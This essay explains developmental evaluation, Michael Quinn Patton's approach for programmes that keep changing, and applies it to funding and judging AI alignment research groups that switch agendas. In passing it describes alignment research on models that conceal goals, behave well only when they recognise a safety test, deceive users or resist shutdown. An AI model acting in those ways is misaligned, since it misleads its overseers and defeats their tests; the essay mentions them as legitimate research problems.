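# Developmental evaluation for alignment research organizations that change their agendas

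## Evaluating a fixed programme, and why alignment research rarely is one

Programme evaluation is the systematic study of an organized activity, such as a vaccination campaign or a job-training scheme, to find out how well it works and what to do about it. Governments, charities and aid agencies use it to decide what to fund. Most of the standard methods only work if the activity stays the same long enough to be measured. The evaluator Michael Quinn Patton devised developmental evaluation for work that does not meet this condition because its goals and methods are still taking shape. It could plausibly be tried in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, where groups often drop one line of work for another and funders still want to know whether their money did any good.

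Evaluators borrow many of their methods from researchers but use them for a different purpose. According to *CDC Program Evaluation Framework, 2024*, the guide of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Kidder, Fierro and colleagues, 2024), researchers mainly want knowledge that holds beyond the case they study, while evaluators want to improve a programme and inform decisions about it. The guide defines a programme as any set of related activities with an intended outcome, and its examples range from outbreak investigations to research initiatives. An AI safety group's work fits this definition, but it rarely has the fixed form that evaluators usually need a programme to have.

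### An everyday programme

England's free school breakfast clubs are a typical case. The government's summary business case, *Free breakfast clubs* (2026), describes support for every school with primary-aged children to run a free club for all pupils from reception to year 6 (roughly ages four to eleven). The national rollout is phased, starting in the 2026–27 financial year. Officials expect fewer children to start the day hungry and more to arrive in class ready to learn. They also expect parents to spend less on food and childcare, and to find it easier to work.

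The clubs are the evaluand, the thing being evaluated. The OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) applies the term to interventions, like the clubs, and to whole institutions, like the school that runs one. The second use matters a good deal for research groups.

A theory of change is a stated account of how an activity should lead to its intended effect, including the assumptions that connect each step to the next. Magic Breakfast's *Theory of change 2026* (2026) provides part of this account for breakfast clubs by linking hunger to poor working memory and trouble sustaining attention in class. It also lists stigma and long journeys to school among the barriers children face. Either could prevent a club from having its intended effect, since a hungry child who feels singled out, or whose bus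 arrives at nine, gets no breakfast.

A logic model is the same account in the form of a diagram or table, from resources at one end to long-term results at the other. A simple one for a breakfast club might look like this:

| Step | In the breakfast club | What must hold for the next step to follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Money, food, staff, a hall | Staff will come in early |
| Activities | Serving breakfast before lessons | Hungry children turn up |
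| Outputs | Number of breakfasts | The children would otherwise have eaten less |
| Outcomes | Fewer hungry pupils, better attention | Hunger was holding their learning back |
| Impacts | Pupils learn more | |

The items in the upper rows are easy to count, but the club exists to produce the results in the lower rows. An evaluator who only counts breakfasts learns that the kitchen works, but not whether the club achieves those results.

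### Formative and summative evaluation

The two standard kinds of evaluation got their names in a 1960s argument about school curricula, which Clinton and Hattie (2024) recount in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*. Lee Cronbach held that evaluators contribute more by improving a course while it can still be changed than by appraising a finished one. Michael Scriven, one of the founders of evaluation as a discipline, replied that the final appraisal was just as valuable. He called the first kind of evaluation formative and the second summative.

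Scriven later distinguished the two by purpose in *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*. Formative evaluation aims to improve the merit, worth or significance of what is being evaluated. Summative evaluation provides a basis for "dispositional decisions" about it, which in practice means decisions to keep, expand or close it. Robert Stake's well-known analogy compares formative evaluation to the cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it. A head teacher who checks the attendance sheet in October and opens the breakfast club fifteen minutes earlier is doing formative evaluation, while a ministry that uses the same sheet to decide whether to keep paying for the club is doing summative evaluation.

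That the same sheet can serve both is a point on which Clinton and Hattie insist. The difference lies in the purpose, and formative work needs no less rigour, because a careless correction midway sends the whole project in the wrong direction. (Usage does vary. For Kidder and colleagues a formative evaluation is a check on whether an approach is feasible and acceptable before full implementation, which is narrower than Scriven's sense.)

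Scriven's distinction also implies an order, with formative evaluation first. *Developmental Evaluation* (Guijt, Kusters and colleagues, 2012), a report on a seminar with Patton, describes formative evaluation as preparation. A project needs time to sort out its early difficulties and settle into a model, and evaluators should judge the model as a whole only after that. Before Scriven drew the distinction, evaluators tended to make that judgment too early, and they often still do. Guijt and colleagues note that funders frequently have to decide about renewal before a project ends, so the mid-term review serves as the overall judgment and the final report is used as advice for the next round.

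### What goes wrong when the programme changes midway

Suppose that a school opens its club in September, serving cereal and toast. In January it switches to a hot meal and adds half an hour of reading with a teaching assistant. In July an evaluator finds that pupils' scores on an attention test have risen six points more than at similar schools with no club. Those schools stand in for the counterfactual, what would have happened without the club, so six points is a fair estimate of the club's effect over the whole year.

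But which club achieved it? Say the cereal version ran for a third of the school year and the hot-meal version for two thirds, and that effects add up in proportion to time. Write *a* for the gain that a full year of cereal would have produced and *b* for the gain from a full year of hot meals and reading. Then

6 = ⅓*a* + ⅔*b*

and this is one equation with two unknowns. Both versions might be worth six points. The cereal might be worth nothing and the hot meals nine, or the cereal eighteen and the hot meals nothing. A ministry that wants to copy the January version across the country needs to know *b*, and even if neither version did any harm, *b* could lie anywhere from zero to nine.

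An attention test in January would have supplied the missing equation, if someone had thought to run it before the switch and the effects of the cereal months had not carried over into the spring. This is manageable with one planned change, but with five unplanned ones each version runs for only a few weeks, so any measurements are noisy, and usually nobody took any. Summative evaluation therefore needs a stable evaluand, or what Patton, according to Guijt and colleagues, calls an "it".

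The six points are still decent evidence that this school used its year well, even though they are poor evidence about which club to copy. Evaluators can still judge an institution after changes that invalidate their evaluation of its programme.

### What alignment research is, and who does it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check their work directly. Some of this research is mathematical, but much of it is experimental. For example, researchers might train a model to conceal a goal, then test whether colleagues who do not know the goal can uncover it. The wider field of AI safety also includes misuse and security, and many groups work on both alignment and these other problems.

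Independent nonprofits do a good deal of alignment research, often with small staffs and a handful of grants. University groups do more of it, typically a professor with doctoral students, funded by foundations and public science agencies. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, fund their own alignment teams from revenue and investment, so the "funder" there is a manager who can reassign people at short notice. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which does its own research and funds outside researchers. Philanthropy funds much of the nonprofit work, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is a prominent source. Whether a grant succeeded therefore matters most for the nonprofits and university groups.

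An alignment group's research agenda is what it works on at a given time. It has three parts: a problem, a method, and a reason to think that success would make AI safer. Suppose a group's problem is that a model may behave well in safety tests because it recognizes that it is being tested. The group's method is to train small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to try to detect that recognition as it happens. The group expects this to make AI safer because developers with a working probe could discount good behaviour from a model that knew it was being tested, and so would be less likely to release a dangerous one.

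The expected benefit corresponds to the lower rows of the breakfast table, but it is much harder to check. An evaluator can test pupils' attention within the year. A benefit from alignment research may depend on systems that do not exist yet, or consist of an accident that never happens. Papers and software are easy to count, but like the number of breakfasts, they are outputs rather than benefits.

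An agenda change, or pivot, replaces one or more of the three parts. If the group gives up on probes and studies the model's written reasoning instead, it has a new method for the same problem. If it decides that developers would ignore its warnings and starts building the same probes for regulators, only the reason has changed, and an outsider who reads its papers might not notice. Adjusting a probe does not count as an agenda change. The line between a large refinement and a new method is unclear, so a group has some freedom to describe its history in whichever way suits it.

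Such changes are to be expected. A breakfast club repeats what its staff already know how to do, whereas a research group is trying to find out whether its method works at all, and quite often it doesn't. Developers also release new models every few months, and a problem that looked urgent in one generation can look solved, or hopeless, in the next.

### The first goal and the last goal

Suppose the group receives a two-year grant to build its probes. After eight months, its researchers discover that the probes respond to the wording of the test questions rather than to what the model recognizes. They switch to writing tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. When the grant ends, an evaluator has to decide whether it succeeded, given that the group has a respectable set of these tests but no working probe.

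One option is to judge the group by the original goal in its application. This is the natural reading of summative evaluation as OECD/IsDB define it, a study at the end of an intervention, or a phase of it, to determine how far the anticipated outcomes came about. By that standard, the group failed, and another group that noticed the same flaw, said nothing and delivered a mediocre probe on schedule would have done better. Because this standard penalizes groups for acting on what they learn, researchers who expect it have good reason to stop looking for flaws in their own work, or to write applications so vague that no result could count as failure.

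The alternative is to judge the group by the goal it was pursuing when the money ran out. But by month twenty the researchers know roughly what they can finish and can adopt that as their goal, so almost any competent group would pass. Kidder and colleagues want evaluators to document an evaluation's purpose, design and methods before it starts so that nobody can tailor it to produce a particular finding. Developmental evaluation is open to the same objection. According to BetterEvaluation's *Developmental evaluation*, a summary based on Patton's own comparison, traditional evaluators measure success against goals set in advance, while developmental evaluators may change their measures as the work unfolds.

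Three approaches partly solve this problem. The OECD/IsDB definition allows a verdict on a single phase, so an evaluator could judge the eight months of probe work and the sixteen months of test-writing separately. That helps only if someone recorded, at the time, when one phase ended and what the group expected of the next. The evaluator could instead set goals aside and ask how good the work was. This is closer to Scriven's own view; in Clinton and Hattie's account, even his formative evaluator asks how good a course is, not how well it meets its goals. But while people at least roughly agree on what makes a curriculum good, alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so a verdict on quality can become a verdict on whose theory of AI risk is right. The evaluator could also evaluate the institution, as with the school that used its year well, and judge whether the group made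 sensible decisions on the evidence it had. This looks the most promising of the three, but it too requires a record of what the group knew and when, and good decisions can still lead to research that nobody needs.

Evaluators in other fields have faced the same difficulty. In *Developmental evaluation*, McDonald (2016) places Patton's approach at the stage before there is a complete model to improve or assess. OECD/IsDB advise that when an intervention is complex or highly uncertain, an early check on whether it can be evaluated credibly may point to developmental evaluation as the better choice.

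### Evaluating models, papers and organizations

Most people in AI safety use "evaluation", or "eval", to mean a test of an AI model, for example of whether it can write working malware, deceives its users or will resist shutdown. This has little to do with evaluating a programme. Reviewers at journals and conferences evaluate papers by asking whether the claims are new and the evidence is sound. A funder or a board evaluates an organization by asking what its work has achieved and whether to keep supporting it. Scriven's list of things that people evaluate similarly separates programmes, products, personnel and proposals.

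A group can write excellent tests of AI models without anyone having evaluated the group itself, and it can publish well-reviewed papers on an agenda that never improves safety. Formative, summative and developmental evaluation, as Scriven and Patton use the terms, all assess the organization and its programme of work, which is the kind of evaluation that matters for a group that has changed its agenda.

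## What developmental evaluation is, and what it is not

### The Minnesota leadership programme

Patton devised developmental evaluation for a client who refused a summative one. *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* (Patton, 2010) describes a five-year contract to evaluate a leadership programme for small rural communities in Minnesota, with two and a half years of formative evaluation followed by two and a half of summative evaluation. The formative half went well, and staff widened their recruitment, added to the curriculum and, after follow-up interviews with graduates, began to support them.

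Then Patton told the staff to stop changing the programme. Each new group would have to go through the same version, because otherwise he could not attribute any results to it. He was right by the standards of summative evaluation. The breakfast club had the same problem, since nobody could tell which version of it had raised pupils' scores. But the staff were aghast, because they did not want to teach a fixed course to people whose circumstances kept changing. Immigrants were moving into the area, the internet was just arriving, and small towns were becoming parts of regional networks.

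The director proposed continuing with formative evaluation. Patton answered that formative evaluation was supposed to lead to summative evaluation, and asked when the director wanted that. The director said never, if it meant standardizing the programme, and asked whether that was all evaluators had to offer. It more or less was, so Patton suggested "developmental evaluation", which by his own account he had thought of about a minute earlier. He explained, with some hesitation, that it was the kind where you keep developing.

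The arrangement lasted more than six years. Patton and two colleagues joined the programme's design team and changed the evaluation's design every year as new questions came up. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report, although the foundation's board had to make funding decisions during that time.

Patton later told the story a little differently in *What is Essential in Developmental Evaluation* (Patton, 2016), published in the *American Journal of Evaluation*. In this version, the staff and the foundation's leaders reached their view gradually during the formative years, and the name came out of several discussions. Patton also explains why he wanted a new name. Evaluators had begun to call any study at the end of a programme summative and any study in the middle formative, even when it only checked that the programme was on schedule. He could have stretched "formative"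 to cover the Minnesota work, and few people would have objected, but he wanted the word to keep its original link to a later summative test.

Patton first wrote about the approach under this name in a 1994 article, but found few chances to practise it until after a dinner in Montreal in 1998 with the president of the J.W. McConnell Family Foundation and the director of a leadership programme. They had been looking for an evaluator who could cope with a curriculum that was still changing. Patton recalls the dinner in his foreword to *A Developmental Evaluation Companion* by Gamble, McKegg and Cabaj (2021). The foundation later paid for workshops that trained Canadian evaluators in the approach. Patton's book followed in 2010 (many writers, including Patton, date it 2011), and a volume of twelve cases in 2016.

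### The definition

Developmental evaluation gives people evidence for deciding what to do next while they are creating or adapting something in complex conditions. In the 2010 chapter, Patton's examples of what they might be developing include new projects, products, organizational changes and policy reforms. The evaluator usually belongs to the team, asks evaluative questions, collects data quickly and helps the team interpret them.

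Patton calls a situation complex when people are very uncertain about what would solve the problem and the main parties disagree about what to do. A difficult task does not qualify if everyone agrees how to attempt it.

The definition does not require a particular method. An evaluator may use interviews, surveys, cost analysis or even quick randomized trials, as long as the results come in time to be useful. Gamble and colleagues therefore distinguish developmental evaluation by its purpose, which is to support adaptation. This makes the approach very flexible, but also makes it hard to tell when someone is not doing it.

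### Making something better, and making it different

Patton separates developmental from formative evaluation mainly because improving a programme means making it better, whereas developing it means making it different. In *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*, Patton (2016) says that people develop a programme because its context or clientele has changed, because they have learned something important, or because someone has found a new answer to an old problem. His examples include a programme for white high-school dropouts from poor families that has to start serving immigrants or people coming out of prison, and a classroom course that moves online. He argues that health authorities facing a new disease such as Ebola have to invent procedures as well as improve existing ones.

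Patton also extends Stake's analogy of the cook and the guests tasting the soup. Developmental evaluation starts earlier, when the chef walks round the market to see what is fresh and thinks about who is coming, what they ate last time and how adventurous to be. If the chef settles on a standard recipe, formative and summative evaluation are enough. If the chef invents a dish for these particular guests, there is room for developmental evaluation. The analogy covers only part of the approach because it puts all the development before the cooking, whereas the Minnesota programme had been serving participants for more than two years when its staff refused to settle on a fixed design.

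A story that Patton borrows from the surgeon Atul Gawande helps show the difference. Doctors at the Walter Reed military hospital had considerable success saving wounded soldiers from blindness, but they asked why so many soldiers had eye injuries in the first place. They learned from their patients that young soldiers thought the protective goggles were ugly. The military switched to better-looking eyewear, and the injury rate fell. The doctors had moved from improving their treatment to a different problem, which was how to prevent the injuries.

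In an earlier article for Nonprofit Quarterly, Patton goes further and argues that a change need not be an improvement. People do something different because their understanding or the world has changed, and this doesn't imply a judgment of what they did before. He quotes Jean Gornick, who ran an organization in Duluth, as saying that her staff had done the best they knew how and were now at a different place.

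Patton's distinction between development and improvement is reasonable when circumstances have changed, but less convincing when people change course because they were wrong. If researchers abandon a probe because it turns out to respond to the wording of the questions, they have judged the probe inadequate, and it would be odd for an evaluator to call the next method merely different. Patton also doesn't keep the two ideas fully separate. His article for Nonprofit Quarterly describes the evaluator's team as engaged in "continuous improvement". The 2010 chapter changes this phrase to "continuous development", but elsewhere still describes the evaluator as improving the intervention.

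Patton remarks that moving a course online changes the criteria for judging its success, as well as its content and teaching. This suggests a firmer way to distinguish development from improvement, by whether the measure of success has to change. A teacher who improves a classroom course can keep using last year's measure, but one who moves it online may need a new one, since attendance, for instance, no longer means the same thing. On this reading, adjusting a probe so that it makes fewer errors is an improvement, because the error rate remains the right thing to measure. Replacing the probe with tests that a model cannot tell from ordinary use is a development, because the probe's error rate does not measure how well the tests work. Developments bother funders more than improvements do because a group that changes its measure of success can no longer show progress on the old one.

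### The eight principles

Patton and his colleagues drew up eight principles after reading the cases for the 2016 volume. Patton presents them as advice and does not list what they forbid, but each excludes something. The middle column below condenses the wording in Utilization-Focused Evaluation's *The Niche and Nature of Principles-Focused Evaluation*, from Patton's website.

| Principle | What the evaluator does | What this rules out |
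| --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental purpose | Helps people see what they are developing, in what pattern and with what consequences | A study that only checks delivery against a plan |
| Evaluation rigor | Asks probing questions, challenges assumptions and gathers evidence with suitable methods | Pleasant team discussions with no data behind them |
| Utilization focus | Works from start to finish for particular people who intend a particular use | A report for anyone who might be interested |
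| Innovation niche | Shows how the work involves innovation or adaptation | An evaluation of a settled routine |
| Complexity perspective | Expects surprises and redesigns the evaluation when they come | Treating every departure from the plan as a mistake |
| Systems thinking | Attends to relationships, differing viewpoints and the boundaries of the study | Studying a project as if nothing around it mattered |
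| Co-creation | Develops the evaluation together with the work, so that each shapes the other | Designing the study alone and trying not to influence the work |
| Timely feedback | Reports when findings can still inform a choice | Reporting only at mid-term and at the end |

The utilization focus comes from Patton's older and more general approach, utilization-focused evaluation, in which the evaluator finds out who will use the findings and for what, then chooses a suitable design. If the users want a summative verdict, the evaluator provides one. Developmental evaluation is the special case in which the users are innovators and the use is development. Funders can also be users, and in Utilization-Focused Evaluation, Patton expects them to use the findings in funding decisions.

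Systems thinking in an evaluation includes deciding whom and what to study. The alignment group's results will make AI safer only if developers trust its probes and act on them. An evaluator who looks only at the group's laboratory has in effect left the developers out of the study. That may be reasonable, since every study has to leave something out, but the evaluator ought to make the choice deliberately and be able to defend it.

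Patton goes too far when he calls counterfactuals meaningless under complexity, in a table that contrasts developmental with traditional evaluation. His reason is that too many things interact for anyone to say what would otherwise have happened. Yet he also recommends quick randomized trials, whose comparison groups provide counterfactuals. He does warn that any single contrast in the table is arguable and oversimplified. A more defensible claim would be that an evaluator often cannot estimate what a whole changing programme achieved, but can still test a particular step, for example by checking whether pupils pay more attention after a hot meal than after cereal.

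Developmental evaluation differs from similar approaches in three of its eight principles, which are its developmental purpose, its interest in innovation under complexity and, above all, co-creation. Rigour, attention to users and prompt feedback would improve almost any evaluation, and a good formative evaluator provides all of them. A developmental evaluator sets out to change what they are studying, which most evaluators try to avoid, and this raises questions about their independence.

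### Five purposes

Patton lists five situations that call for developmental evaluation, and Gamble and colleagues supply an example of each:

1. People keep adapting an existing programme or organization to new conditions, as when a mentoring organization changes its hiring and training to suit a more diverse community.
2. People take general principles that worked elsewhere and adapt them to a new place. A coalition against homelessness does this across the neighbourhoods of a large city.
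3. People respond quickly to a crisis, as public health agencies did in the COVID-19 pandemic.
4. People shape a new idea until it is ready for ordinary evaluation. The example is an innovation lab that works on energy projects led by Indigenous communities.
5. People try to change a whole system, often at several levels at once, such as the logging industry in British Columbia.

Gamble and colleagues add that an evaluation may serve several of these purposes or move from one to another. But whether the development is ever supposed to end matters more to anyone who has to judge the work.

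### Preformative and nonsummative use

Suppose a charity wants a school breakfast scheme that any school could copy, but does not yet know what it should look like. It tries a sit-down meal at one school, a trolley in the corridor at another and paper bags at the gate of a third. Every fortnight an evaluator reports how many hungry children ate and what the staff found difficult. The charity drops the bags, combines the trolley with a few tables and after a year writes instructions for running the scheme. This is the preformative use of developmental evaluation, because there is not yet a model to improve. Once the charity has written the instructions, a formative evaluator can help shorten the queues, and a summative evaluator can later compare schools that use the scheme with schools that do not.

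Suppose a school serves a hostel for newly arrived families, and its intake changes every term. Its staff expect to keep redesigning breakfast as long as the families keep changing. An evaluator gives them the same kind of fortnightly evidence, and they use it to decide what to change, expand or stop. This is nonsummative use. No version will ever be finished for other schools to copy, so there will never be a good time to test one. The Minnesota programme was an example of this.

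The two evaluators differ in what their funders can expect, though someone who visited both in the same week might see no difference. The charity's funders have to wait for their summative evaluation, but they can reasonably ask when it will come and what would make the scheme ready for it. The hostel school's funders should never expect a verdict on a model. If they want a judgment, it has to be about something else, such as whether the children are eating or whether the staff have responded sensibly to each new intake.

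Patton's term "nonsummative" is therefore narrower than it may appear. It excludes an overall judgment on whether a model works and others should adopt it. It does not exempt anyone from decisions about money or prevent outsiders from judging the organization.

People will not always know at the start which way they are using developmental evaluation. Patton allows that some models that emerge from exploration go on to ordinary testing, while others stay in development. A team can therefore deceive itself or others by calling its work preformative for years and repeatedly delaying the promised test to make another revision. The charity could guard against this by stating at the start what would count as ready, such as a written procedure that a school can follow without help.

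An alignment group could well have both uses for developmental evaluation. It might be developing a method of testing models that it hopes other laboratories will adopt, which would be the preformative use, while expecting its agenda as a whole to keep changing with each generation of models. A funder who asked for a summative evaluation of "the group's work" would then have to say whether it meant the method or the agenda.

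### Similar practices

Developmental evaluation resembles several other kinds of work, and Patton separates it from most of them by purpose. Monitoring is the easiest to distinguish. Someone who monitors a programme tracks indicators fixed in advance, such as breakfasts served per week, and compares them with targets. A developmental evaluator can use these figures to spot a change but seldom to explain it, and Patton calls them "fairly useless" for noticing effects that nobody predicted.

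Speed alone does not make an evaluation developmental. Patton gives the example of police commanders who move officers to a district as soon as crime rises there. They use data in real time, but to apply a method they already have. If instead a national gang were moving in, and the police built a new task force and kept changing it as the gang adapted, an evaluation that supported them would be developmental. Patton reported in 2016 that some practitioners had come to prefer the name "real-time evaluation" for developmental evaluation, which is a little confusing.

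Action research is closer to developmental evaluation. In action research, people study a practical problem in their own work to solve it, such as why patients miss follow-up appointments. Patton concedes that the methods can be identical, but distinguishes the two by saying that action research solves particular problems while developmental evaluation supports innovation and changes to systems. This distinction is weak, because a clinic that investigates missed appointments may end up replacing appointments altogether, and it is hard to see when its staff would have switched from one to the other.

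Organizational development helps an organization run more smoothly, for example by improving its communication or division of labour. A research group might badly need this help and have no use for developmental evaluation, or it might need only developmental evaluation, since a harmonious group can work efficiently on the wrong problem.

The management consultant Nathaniel Foote, whom Patton quotes at length, compares developmental evaluation more systematically with summative evaluation and consulting, along two dimensions. One is whether the work focuses more on the intervention or on the actor. A summative evaluator for a ministry wants to know whether breakfast clubs work, regardless of who runs them. A consultant to a head teacher wants to know what this head teacher should do next, and does not need to know whether it would work elsewhere. Foote places developmental evaluation midway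 between the two, because in a complex system the character of an intervention depends on the people who carry it out.

Foote's other dimension is the frame, the actors' picture of the system they work in and how they could influence it. The frame is defined and fixed in conventional evaluation and consulting, whereas in developmental evaluation it is dynamic, and the evaluator helps the actors test and change it. Foote regards this as the most important difference. It is also the most relevant to agenda changes, because a group that changes only its reason for a line of work has still changed its frame.

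The claim that intervention and actor are inseparable fits research less well. A leadership course may depend on who teaches it, but other scientists should be able to reproduce a scientific result, and a probe that works only for its inventors is defective. The choice of what to study next does depend heavily on the people involved. An evaluator can therefore treat a research group's findings as separable from the group, but its decisions much less so.

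Developmental evaluation is also different from development evaluation, the usual term for the evaluation of foreign aid. Several aid agencies have used developmental evaluation, but most evaluations of aid are of other kinds. The similarity between the terms often causes confusion in translation, so Ricardo Wilson-Grau, who works in Spanish and Portuguese, calls the approach "evaluation for the development of an innovation".

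### Evaluations that are developmental only in name

A developmental evaluator may use any method, in any order, and change the design halfway, so we need some other way to tell when an evaluation is not developmental. In the 2010 chapter, Patton offers a simple test, which asks whether the purpose is to help develop something, whether something is being developed, and what came of it. This test is too permissive. A research group that changed its agenda would have developed something whether or not its evaluator contributed anything, and an evaluator can easily claim that the purpose was to help.

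Patton knows that people misuse the label "developmental evaluation". An experienced practitioner told him that most people who say they are doing it are not. This is one person's impression, and Patton gives no count to support it. He does cite Miller and Campbell's systematic review of 47 studies labelled as empowerment evaluation, a different approach in which communities take charge of evaluating their own programmes. Miller and Campbell found that practitioners varied widely in how far they followed that approach's principles. Developmental evaluation is at least as loosely specified, so its practice probably varies widely too.

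Patton describes some ways developmental evaluation goes wrong. Staff who dislike planning say they will make it up as they go along, and call this developmental. Funders ask for a developmental evaluation without knowing what it involves, then demand a conventional summative report halfway through. Gamble and colleagues use the term "DE-Like" for evaluations that mainly serve another purpose, and also for those that are developmental in name while the organization has little appetite for change. They accept evaluations that mix purposes, and say that in their experience the purposes are never cleanly separate.

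Patton is firmer in the journal article, where he says that all eight principles are essential and evaluators may not pick among them. But he treats the principles as sensitizing concepts, an idea from the sociologist Herbert Blumer, rather than as a checklist. A sensitizing concept gives an investigator something to look for, but its exact meaning is settled in each setting. Poverty is one of Patton's examples. The Northwest Area Foundation, a US funder that works to reduce poverty, found that many people in states such as Iowa and Montana who met every official definition of poverty did not consider themselves poor. Patton argues that "innovation" will likewise mean different things in different places, and that a universal measure of it would miss much of what matters.

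Patton judges an evaluation by whether someone who reads the report, or talks to the people involved, can see how each principle affected what those people did and what resulted. He calls this "manifest sensitivity" and uses it instead of scoring evaluations against fixed criteria. He lets an evaluator leave a principle unstated if there is a good reason. For example, if a funder objects to the word "complexity", the evaluator can avoid it and still deal with surprise and adaptation, as long as the report explains the arrangement.

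This is a reasonable account of how an expert recognizes good work, but it does little to guard against bad work. Patton sets no threshold, so two experts could read the same report and disagree. The principles also have not had a hard test so far. Patton wrote them after reading the cases in the 2016 volume, whose authors had not seen them, so their fit with those cases is little evidence that they would identify work wrongly labeled developmental evaluation.

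Patton does not want plain measures such as counts and times for developmental evaluation, but his own closing example depends on them. He writes that a colonoscopy is not always a colonoscopy, citing a study of twelve experienced specialists in which some were ten times better than others at finding growths that can turn into cancer. Some finished in under five minutes, while others took twenty or more. The example is a good warning against trusting labels, but the researchers discovered these differences by counting growths and timing the doctors.

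According to Gamble and colleagues, the United Nations Population Fund built a framework in 2020 for checking the quality of its developmental evaluations. The framework kept the eight principles, added three more and specified practices for each.

Misuse of the term "developmental evaluation" has become harder to challenge because the term now covers more. In 2010 Patton called the niche "small and demanding" and insisted that the approach was not appropriate for every situation, "not even close". In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Gamble and colleagues quoted him as saying that "all evaluators must now become developmental evaluators". He was making a point about turbulence and the need to adapt, and may not have meant it as a definition. If taken literally, however, the statement would mean that the term no longer distinguishes one kind of evaluation from another.

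Some of the principles can still be tested with ordinary evidence. If nobody on the team can name a decision that the evaluator's findings informed, the evaluation had no developmental use, whatever its purpose. If the findings are dated after the decisions, the feedback was not timely. If the evaluator ran good meetings but gathered no data, the evaluation was not rigorous. If the team was never prepared to change anything, there was no development to support. An outsider with access to dated records could check all of this in an afternoon. Whether the evaluator thought in terms of systems and complexity is a matter of judgment, so it is much easier to show that an evaluation is not developmental than to show that it is.

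## What the embedded evaluator does, and whether such an evaluator can stay independent

An embedded evaluator works inside the team. *DE 201* (Dozois, Langlois and Blanchet-Cohen, 2010) describes the job in detail, drawing on YouthScape, a three-year programme to involve young people in community life in several Canadian cities, where each site had its own evaluator. It gives no step-by-step instructions, because the right method depends on the situation, but the work has a rough order. The school beside the hostel, which keeps redesigning its breakfast as families come and go, can illustrate this order.

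### Before the evaluator starts

People who ask for an evaluation do not always want to hear the results. Patton says novices commonly make the mistake of assuming they do, so an evaluator should first check whether the group is ready. His ten signs of readiness include a willingness to take risks rather than just talk about them, tolerance for ambiguity, and a funder who understands developmental evaluation. He and Kate McKegg advise against using it where key people need a high level of certainty, cannot spare the time or refuse to hear bad news. Dozois and colleagues also ask how the group handles failure, who really makes its decisions and whether infighting or unstable funding could derail the work. They don't insist on every condition, but warn that preparing a group that is not ready can take considerable time.

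These lists make it harder to tell how well the approach works. A group that takes risks, admits failure and listens to bad news would probably learn a good deal without an embedded evaluator. If evaluators turn away groups that lack these habits, the evaluators' successes will partly reflect which groups they accepted.

The evaluator and the group next agree on who will use the findings and for which decisions. At the hostel school, the head and the cook decide what to serve, while a charity pays for it. Dozois and colleagues reproduce a grid of Patton's that sorts people by their power over the work and their interest in it. The hostel parents have a strong interest but very little power, and the advice in the grid is to help such people take part. The evaluator and the group also settle at this stage what the charity will see. If staff discover halfway through that their evaluator has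 been writing to the funder, they will stop confiding in the evaluator.

Patton starts with three general questions: what the team is developing, how anyone should judge it, and what should come next. Dozois and colleagues make such questions specific in a "learning framework", a single page that sets out what the group needs to watch and learn. They prefer it to a conventional evaluation framework because targets and indicators soon go out of date when goals keep changing. In Calgary, ten people involved in a project for teenagers who had drifted away from school named the project's main threats and opportunities. The five most common themes became the framework. They included how the partner organizations would work together and how to keep young people at the centre.

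This is a quick way to find out what people already worry about, but it won't reveal a problem that nobody has noticed. It is also hard to say what would show that a project had failed to keep young people at the centre. Dozois and colleagues therefore recommend adding progress markers, which are observable changes in what people do. At the hostel school, one marker might be that newly arrived children come to breakfast in their first week. This marker is more useful than a count of hot meals because the staff can keep it when they change the menu.

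### Joining the team and keeping a record

People often make the important decisions outside meetings, so an evaluator who only attends meetings can miss them. In an example that Dozois and colleagues take from Patton, someone has an idea in the shower, calls a colleague and works out the details with a third person over coffee. The plan is more or less settled by the time the committee hears about it. One evaluator needed almost a year to gain access to the small group that made most of the decisions. Another, who had few hours and no place in the office, took people out to lunch but still felt like an outsider.

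For much the same reason, *Implementing Developmental Evaluation* (2019) favours a full-time evaluator and at least a year's work. The guide is by Social Impact, a consultancy that ran pilots for the US aid agency USAID. It is less clear how much the evaluator needs to know about the subject. Dozois and colleagues count expertise in the field as an asset, but according to USAID, participants in one pilot thought it mattered more that the evaluator could recognize broad patterns and get people to act on them. This is more plausible for aid programmes, where an intelligent outsider can follow most of the discussion, than for a team that builds probes. An evaluator who cannot tell a broken probe from a noisy result will not know which patterns to look for.

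In his foreword to Gamble's *A Developmental Evaluation Primer* (2006), Patton promises that the approach will help people be clear about where they started, which forks in the road they took and why, and where they ended up. This requires a decision log, a dated record of what a group expected, what it found, what it decided and why. (USAID included sample reporting logs in an introductory pack on the approach.)

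Suppose 20 children move into the hostel in October and staff expect nearly all of them to come to breakfast, since it is free. Only nine do. Parents explain that the younger ones cannot cross the main road alone. The staff consider starting breakfast later, but decide to send an assistant to walk the children over, and they expect 15 of the next 20 arrivals to come. A good log entry records all of this, including the rejected option and the new expectation. If attendance stays low, the staff can then tell whether they were wrong about the road or the assistant never turned up.

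The evaluator should write the log entry the same day, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Dozois and colleagues also want the log to cover failures and setbacks, because published stories of innovation usually leave them out.

### Getting evidence in time

Real-time feedback reaches the people who need it before they decide. In evaluation, Patton takes "real time" to mean results within a day or two, or at most a couple of weeks, rather than after months or in a quarterly report. It can mean minutes in a hospital and microseconds on a stock exchange. The speed required depends on how soon someone has to act, so a finding that takes three days is too late if the team has already decided. Fast data alone do not make an evaluation developmental, as Patton's example of the police commanders showed.

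An evaluator can use any method that produces findings quickly enough to keep up with changes in the program. At the hostel school, the evaluator could read the attendance sheets on Monday, talk to six parents on Tuesday and give the staff a short survey on Wednesday. The evaluator could even run a small randomized trial, drawing lots to decide which half of the families get the walking escort for the first fortnight, then comparing attendance in the two halves. This works for attendance, which changes within days, but it would not show whether the children learn more.

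Patton lets evaluators change their instruments as they go, for instance by revising baselines and dropping survey questions that reveal little. This keeps the evidence relevant but makes it harder to compare one month with the next. It also creates an opening for abuse, because an evaluator could drop a question whose answers were embarrassing. Unless the log gives the reason, the records would look the same as if the answers had been useless.

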